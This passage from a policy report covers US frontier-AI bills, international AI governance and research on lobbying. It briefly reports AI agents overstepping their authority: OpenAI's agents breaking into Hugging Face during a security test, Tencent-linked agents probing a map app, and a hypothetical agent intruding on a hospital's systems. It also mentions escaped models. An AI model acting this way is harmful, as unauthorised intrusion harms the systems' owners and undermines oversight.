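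Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode judged it meaningfully better than the June draft. Trahan's office collected this praise to promote the bill but also published some of the criticism. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. Several important federal rules would be due 180 days after enactment, so if state laws lapsed on the first day, developers might have few state or federal duties for almost six months. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers, whom the June draft had protected.

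### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. In the new version, an Office of AI Security could order developers to fix faults without waiting for an emergency. The government would assign evaluators to developers. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, which the earlier version did not allow. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that the rewrite also widens incident reporting and adds audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

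Safety groups and state lawmakers had been asking for weaker preemption since June, and they got most of what they wanted. The corrective orders match a July request by Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind California's private-auditor law. Fathom wanted the government to be able to act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan has not publicly credited Fathom, so the match is only circumstantial evidence of its influence. Assigning evaluators addresses the old worry that a developer will shop for a lenient auditor, but it fits less well with Fathom's wish for verifiers to compete. It is unclear who asked for evaluators to be assigned or for the audits of self-improvement.

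Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would be stricter than the 15-day federal deadline in the June draft. But New York's law leaves out many near misses, whereas the July bill would also cover a loss of control that harmed nobody. A judge comparing whole laws might struggle to rank the two. Comparing them clause by clause would be easier and would keep New York's deadline alongside the wider federal definition, but developers would then have to combine the requirements of two laws, the kind of complication that supporters of one national rule want to avoid.

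Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1. He still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on January 3, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. His reluctance makes sense because he has long wanted a national standard, and a floor would let states go beyond it. Trahan needed a Republican partner while Republicans ran the House. From January, Democrats can pass a bill there by themselves, so she has less reason to keep the clause her own allies disliked most. She will still need Republicans in the Senate, and they could be harder to find if she loses Obernolte, whose co-authorship gave the bill its bipartisan reputation.

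### The rival designs

| Proposal | Host | Power over a model | Auditors | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | CAISI | Fines and court injunctions | Licensed, chosen by the developer | Freezes laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Under secretary of commerce | Emergency suspension by the commerce secretary | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Bars new duties in three areas |
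| Trahan's revision (November) | Office of AI Security | Corrective orders | Assigned by the government | Floor |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown order | Left to a separate bill | Its author favours a floor |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST writes the standards | Enforceable safety standards | Independent audits before release | Probably a floor, as in most Democratic proposals |
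| Anthropic's draft (October) | Commerce | Commerce must ask a court to block a model | Registered, but not licensed | Displaces laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

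The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and applies only to systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke into Hugging Face, and one of the agents' models was unreleased. The problem resembles the European dispute over models in testing, but Congress could fix it by changing a definition before the bill becomes law.

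Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles instead of a bill. They include mandatory incident reporting and safety standards that NIST would develop and the government could enforce, according to National Law Review. An independent audit before every release comes closer to pre-release approval than Trahan's emergency orders do. How close depends on whether a developer could release a model that failed the audit.

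Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released another outline, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's revision. Maloy's fellow officeholders in Utah had let Fiefia's bill die that spring. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the outline as the basis for broad safety legislation.

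Others in Congress want much stronger institutions. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed a National AI Charter Authority modelled on the supervision of national banks. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and that companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate and a union representative on their boards. The union seat would give the present-harms coalition a formal role inside the companies, which none of the bills in the table does. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safeguards in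 place.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent an imminent disaster on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

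Safety advocates objected mainly to the procedure. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before a model could be stopped, and no other agency or official could suspend it. If the court took three weeks, the model could remain in use throughout unless a judge granted a temporary order sooner, and an imminent risk may not leave that much time.

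They also objected to the draft's rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act instead requires evaluators to obtain a licence that the government can revoke. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bullock expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

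Anthropic replied that it would revise the draft and admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". This addressed the complaint about state law but not the one about going to court. Involving a judge early is defensible, since the company's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department gave it reason to fear officials who could suspend a product by themselves. The FRONTIER Act addresses that fear through expiry dates and a hearing at which the government must prove its case. This seems a better balance for an emergency, because people could die if an order is wrongly delayed, whereas a mistaken order would cost a company some weeks of revenue.

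The episode also showed that Anthropic's funding had not secured agreement among its allies. Carson helps lead Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, yet ARI opposed the kind of preemption in Anthropic's draft.

By November 30 the company's public position was stronger. Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, give evaluators "employee-like access", and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Casar still thought this insufficient and repeated his call for a ban. Because the outline is not a legal text, it leaves open whether the government would have to go to court before blocking a model. A revised draft bill would be better evidence of how far Anthropic had moved.

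### Which committee would write the law

Some Democrats want a new committee to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 he lost the election for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

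A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it handles bills. Its chair can block a bill by declining to schedule a hearing or a vote. Chairs also control investigations and subpoenas, which do not require the president's help. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Because AI is now so prominent, a chair who gives up jurisdiction over it also gives up hearings, publicity and influence over companies.

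The same rivalry affects where a bill puts the overseer. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on Homeland Security and was referred to the Homeland Security Committee. A bill that combined them would have to choose one department to host the overseer, and one of the two committees would probably lose influence over it for years. Committee chairs therefore have a reason to prefer a particular department regardless of which is better at examining models.

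Supporters of a select committee can point to the June draft, which had to be broken up partly because eight committees had a claim on it. A single committee could hire specialist staff and settle the trade-offs in one place. But it would remove veto points only if the House let it write legislation and took the subject away from the standing committees. Otherwise it would be one more group to consult. The House's earlier AI task force had 24 members, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026, combines more than 20 earlier proposals from work like the task force's. By late November, no committee had taken up the bill for amendment.

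Semafor's account suggests that the chairs are protecting their jurisdiction as well as defending their expertise. They can reasonably argue that their committees know the agencies and laws involved. Energy and Commerce, for instance, has handled consumer protection for decades. But that experience does not explain why several committees should each write part of one safety regime.

### The votes

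The table uses the Democratic totals reported by December 1, and assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats may be able to win the four Republican votes they need in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led on AI, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it takes 11 of the Senate's 44 Republicans and 31 of the House's 173. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act outline have five House Republicans among their named sponsors and authors, and a sixth, Mike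 Lawler of New York, has a bill on standards for AI agents. Even if all six returned in January and voted to override, Democrats would need 25 more.

Absences could make an override slightly easier, because it needs two-thirds of the members who vote. If 15 House Republicans stayed away, the threshold would fall from 290 votes to 280, and Democrats would need 21 Republicans instead of 31. A member who privately liked a bill but feared opposing Trump could help it by not voting.

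Narrow measures have the best chance of large majorities. Wiblin sees signs of support in both parties for incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches. None of these requires members to approve a licensing agency, and a shutdown power can appeal to security advocates and populists as well as to people who fear a catastrophe. However, Wiblin wants Congress to act, and no vote has tested his estimate. In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. But Republican legislators may care more about Trump's opinion than about a general preference that seldom decides elections.

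Audits are a harder case because they usually come with a dispute over state law. A federal ceiling on state rules attracts Republicans and companies that want uniform rules, but it drives away Democrats. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject one. If a ceiling won over ten Republican senators and lost eight Democrats, a bill would have 58 votes, two short of the 60 it needs. With a floor, Democrats might stay united at 56, but they would have less to offer the four Republicans they need. A temporary ceiling that protected existing state laws might attract some members of both parties. However, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia told a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

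Pre-release approval, charters and a ban on superintelligence probably cannot pass in this Congress or the next unless an accident changes many minds. Even Democrats disagree about licensing. Strong designs might have a better chance as part of a bill that Trump does not want to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding limits on chip exports to this year's version. But opponents can keep provisions out of such bills, as Republican leaders found when they tried to add a ban on state AI laws in 2025.

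A compromise could also start in the Senate. Kyler reports that Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a framework that would make companies legally responsible for reducing harm from their models. With Thune's support, such a bill could plausibly get 60 votes. Cruz led the 2025 attempt to freeze state laws, so he may want the bill to bar stricter state rules in return.

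Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended, and in September Obernolte hoped the House would vote on a combined package in December. As of December 4, however, legislators had no clear consensus on the core of a bill, preemption, or a new Senate committee, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills that do not pass by January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

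## International bodies and the need for state consent

If Congress passes one of these bills, the law will bind every developer in the United States, including those that opposed it. An international body has no such power over countries, because a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Inspectors from a global AI agency could enter a lab in San Francisco only if the United States had joined the agency and given them access under American law.

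By early December 2026, governments had issued four summit declarations, created a UN scientific panel, linked their testing institutes in a network, and agreed on a channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but none of these arrangements can order a developer to do anything.

### What consent requires

Moe pointed out that the losers in a domestic fight over an agency cannot opt out of the agency's authority. A country that dislikes an international agency, however, can refuse to join and can often leave later. For the United States to join by treaty, the president and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve, the same share each chamber needs to override a veto. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually withdraw from them.

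The veto calculation from the start of this account also applies to several countries. Suppose there are no international duties (0 on the strictness scale), and the British, Chinese and American governments' ideal levels of strictness are 4, 3 and 2. They would accept treaties up to 8, 6 and 4 respectively, so a treaty all three sign can be no stricter than 4. Without the United States the limit rises to 6, but the treaty would then not cover most of the leading labs. A government might accept a stricter treaty in exchange for something else it wanted, such as access to advanced models.

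States can also consent under pressure. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members because they accepted that power when they joined, but the United States and China are among the five countries that can veto its decisions.

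### Four proposed institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out four models that a new or existing organisation could follow. Its authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Model | Precedents | Most likely supporters | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Concerned researchers and governments without leading labs | Little settled science; political pressure |
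| Standards and inspection agency | The nuclear and civil aviation agencies | The catastrophic-risk coalition, especially its pause wing | Getting countries to join; keeping standards current |
| Joint safety research project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Safety researchers | Access to models; drawing researchers away from labs |
| Technology-sharing body | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Developing countries and China | Misuse of shared models; lack of infrastructure |

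A scientific panel requires the least from governments, which can accept a report on risks without accepting any rule. An inspection agency appeals to people who fear a catastrophe, since one careless country could endanger the others. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, so the idea once had support inside a leading lab too.

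Inspection may also get harder with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Many more countries could then host a developer, and the agency would need consent from each. Ho and colleagues also thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but did not rule it out.

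A joint project would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models, but companies might not want to share their best ones. Sharing technology attracts governments that fear exclusion from AI's benefits. In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that would emphasise access for developing countries. Security advocates worry that a model that helps a poor country's chemists may also help someone make a weapon. An institution can serve both aims by offering access to models in return for accepting inspection, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank offers countries an alternative to enriching their own uranium.

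The light-touch coalition has little reason to want an international inspector, but it might welcome common technical standards that let a company sell the same model everywhere. Many present-harms groups rely on courts and national regulators, which, unlike a global panel, can help someone who has lost a job or benefit.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began with summits, where signing a declaration creates no legal duty.

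| Summit | Main subject | Governments' statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, inclusion and sustainability | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed |
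| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and economic development | More than 80 signatories | Signed | Signed |

The British hosts of the first summit wanted to discuss catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and they got both the United States and China to acknowledge those dangers. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio. In Seoul, 16 developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the commitments as an early attempt to set thresholds for intolerable AI risk.

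France's summit then shifted attention toward investment, jobs and the environment, and Vice President Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. India's summit focused on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and this time the United States signed. Yet Michael Kratsios told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

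The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the agenda moved away from the dangers that had prompted the first meeting. The new agenda partly reflects the hosts' priorities, and it probably also made signing easier, since few governments oppose wider access to technology. Present-harms groups could welcome the attention to inequality, but the later declarations gave no one the power to act on it.

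### The United Nations and the testing network

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish an annual report, but may not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and civil-society groups can discuss the findings at the dialogue, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

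The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against with Paraguay, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection has more force against an inspection agency than against a panel that can only write reports. But American officials may fear that agreed findings would later be used to argue for rules, and many of the panel's supporters want it for that reason.

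China takes the opposite position on where AI should be governed. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also welcomed direct talks with Washington. Supporting the UN is consistent with China's wish for influence among developing countries, and it constrains China little while UN bodies have no power over Chinese labs.

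On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the Security Council about the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. Neither had a vote, and the United States could have vetoed any binding measure they inspired.

The testing institutes formed a more practical group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods and test models together, which can stop two institutes from reaching different results merely because they asked a model different questions. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power to obtain models, and membership did not guarantee access when the United States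 barred foreign institutes from testing the newest American models in 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The article also mentions Anthropic's Mythos as a reason for concern about cyberattacks. The agent incidents happened too late to explain why the dialogue began, but they may explain why the governments added an incident channel in September.

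Both governments announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington that month and also agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the two countries would hold the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the American version, in which a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

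The main public difference was over what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing kept "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither accepts nor contradicts Trump's account.

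The AI dialogue between China and the US is part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a Chinese commerce ministry statement that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. This arrangement puts senior officials with direct access to both leaders in charge, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip exports, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue. Neither man's usual staff specialises in testing models.

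### How an incident channel could work

Suppose an AI agent from an American lab enters a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche said in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion like this was accidental, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A channel between the governments would let American officials explain quickly, but Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them.

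The White House announcement left out most of what the channel needs. InfoCom noted that it gave no starting date, no definition of an incident and no list of the information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the missing steps:

1. Each government requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents.
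2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each assigns technical staff to send and assess the notices.

The United States has not completed the first step. Because US state laws leave out many near misses, the federal government might first learn of the hospital intrusion from the Chinese government. The incident-reporting bills in Congress would therefore help both the channel and domestic regulators.

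Chinese companies may be no more forthcoming. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), which carried his remarks, also reports that an outside security team found agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, seeking information from a map app. Tencent admitted some unintended browsing but said it had found no deliberate targeting.

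The threshold is a matter of judgement. Chan expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, whereas Triolo thought unauthorised access by an agent was a likely trigger. The hospital intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold, but it would meet Chan's only if it disrupted care. A lower threshold would catch more warning signs, but it would make each government reveal more to a rival about its companies' failures and its own weak systems.

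Older notification systems have dealt with similar problems. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to international health rules that require countries to report possible emergencies within a fixed time, and to the IAEA's common scale for classifying nuclear events. With such a scale, officials don't have to argue during a crisis about what counts as serious. AI incidents are harder to classify, because a stolen model, a hacked laboratory and an escaped agent may have little in common.

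Mengesha suggests that companies and agencies file plans in advance for what they would do in given scenarios. The paper cites experiments in which people stopped cooperating to prevent a disaster when they were unsure where the danger point was, partly because they no longer expected others to act. Washington and Beijing could tell each other how they would respond to an escaped agent. However, Mengesha's scheme relies on a public authority to compare the plans and reward good ones, and the two governments have no authority above them.

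### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They discussed AI, but it is unclear whether Bessent and He held the separate session that their teams had planned. The United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the session would take place on November 27, but by early December neither side appeared to have announced a result.

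Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed at their meeting that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have yet to say which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in an hour might meet that wording while exercising little control.

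Trump also announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", although KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules. That same week in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but would accept a bargain with one rival. His position is still softer than the one he took in September.

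In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said before Shenzhen that he expected to exchange best practices on testing models before release. Sharing methods is much easier than agreeing on a duty to use them, because sharing doesn't require either government to change its law.

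### Who shaped these bodies?

Labs and researchers have clearly influenced what governments discuss. Bengio leads the report commissioned at Bletchley, and two chief executives addressed the Security Council. James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the UN advisory group that recommended the panel and dialogue in 2024, and an OpenAI executive was a member. The panel resembles the first of the four models that Ho and colleagues describe, but this is weak evidence that their paper influenced the design, because the UN's much older climate panel also resembles that model.

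Governments decided the mandates, accepting the model that required the least of them and leaving out the monitoring that the catastrophic-risk coalition wanted. Civil-society groups gained the right to speak in the UN dialogue but not to vote. The US–China channel came from talks between trade officials, who reached agreement between September 20 and 23. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council on September 23, so their briefing can't have had much effect on the outcome.

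The Seoul commitments are an exception because the labs made the promises themselves. Each company could choose its own thresholds and tests, which gave the labs more control over the substance than they had over any intergovernmental body.

### Can a weak body become a strong one?

Supporters of modest first steps can cite the treaties protecting the ozone layer. Governments signed a convention in 1985 that mainly promised research and cooperation, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The Seoul commitments also led companies to publish safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois then required such frameworks by law. But that requirement came from state legislatures, which did not need other countries' consent, and a Chinese lab that does no business in those states can ignore it.

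The contrary argument is that weak bodies use up the attention and goodwill that a stronger one would need. A government under pressure to regulate can point to its participation in a dialogue instead of regulating, and officials can spend years agreeing on definitions while models improve. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers some support for this argument, since global emissions have risen despite the assessments it has published since 1990. Its defenders can reply that emissions might have risen faster without it.

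A weak body can replace a strong one only if the countries that matter would have been willing to join the strong one. There is little sign that the United States and China were. Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on November 16, three days before the presidents met. The incident channel therefore probably did not displace anything stronger between the two countries.

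The risk that global negotiations will replace other action is greater among countries that might agree without the United States and China. Britain, the EU and others could set common testing requirements for any model sold in their markets, as the EU already does alone, and American labs would have to comply or lose customers. If those governments wait for Washington and Beijing to agree first, the least willing country will determine how strict the rules are, even where its consent was not needed.

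## What studies of lobbying and influence have measured

Most of the evidence about who influences AI oversight comes from single contests, such as the one over SB 1047, where the outcome has many possible causes. Some researchers have compared what hundreds of organisations ask governments for and what evidence they offer. Others have interviewed experts or built formal models. None of these studies measures how much a group's lobbying changed a law on frontier AI.

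### What businesses and other groups wanted in Europe

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses responses to a consultation that the European Commission held between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the study excludes 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505. According to the preprint (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), these came from 201 businesses and business associations, 109 NGOs, 85 academic institutions and 110 others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

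Respondents rated six worries about AI, including discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six possible legal requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, on the same scale. The table gives the average score the researchers' model predicts for each type of respondent.

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
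|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than everyone else, but their average was above 4, so most of them did not oppose mandatory rules altogether. However, respondents could call a requirement important without committing to anything, and the questions did not specify how strict each requirement would be. A company that has an annual review in mind and a union that wants a person to check every decision could both give human oversight a 5.

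Technology companies made up about a quarter of the businesses. They seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, by 0.4 points, though the difference was only weakly significant. They supported requirements about as much as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. This is consistent with how France and Germany advocated for their start-ups in 2023, although the study covers the views of organisations, not governments.

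The responses predate the dispute over general-purpose models. About a quarter of the respondents were based in Belgium, where many lobbying groups have an office near the EU institutions. These groups' influence on the final Act "remains to be determined", according to the preprint.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared responses to the 2020 consultation with the Act as adopted. Requests about oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final text than broad claims about values or strategy. Lake attributes this to institutional filtering. Officials can turn a request for record-keeping into an enforceable article, but they can't easily do that with a wish for AI to serve humanity. A company's request might therefore survive because drafters could use it, regardless of who made it. Lake does not claim to show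 that any group caused the result.

### Experts on capture, and a study of the Biden years

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information.

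These figures show how many experts thought of each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture is also a problem. It requires a result that harms the public interest, so a missing law counts as capture only if the law was needed. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio could agree about what a company did and still disagree about whether it was capture.

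At an international relations conference in Bologna in August 2025, researchers presented a study that applied the advocacy coalition framework to American AI policy under President Biden. They identified one coalition of "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal rules, and another of "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter ones. They concluded that the first coalition had effectively influenced policy in favour of limited regulation.

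That may be right, but the first coalition had an easier task, because it mostly needed Congress to do nothing, and many bills fail without organised opposition. The study would need to estimate what Congress would have done if nobody had lobbied against regulation. It may also need more than two coalitions, since people who fear a catastrophe and people concerned with present harms often want different institutions.

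### The evidence in public comments

When an American agency writes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over the agency's decisions. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies.

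The agencies had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source the commenters cited and compared its results with a sample they had labelled by hand.

| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
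|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil-society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so businesses may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

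These results are evidence against the idea that businesses overwhelm agencies with research in their comments. But businesses mostly cited websites, and the researchers did not know what was on them. A developer's technical report on its own model could count as a website and might contain information that officials cannot get elsewhere.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. Of the 779 organisations and people in this analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These results do not support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

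The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues review research on other subjects, which has found mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Counting references would exaggerate influence, because agencies often mention comments they have rejected so that they can defend the rule in court.

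Comments are also only one channel of influence. Tran and colleagues believe industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They cite Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, on the media, and Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, on testimony. Leach analyzes the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024.

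### What lobbying registers leave out

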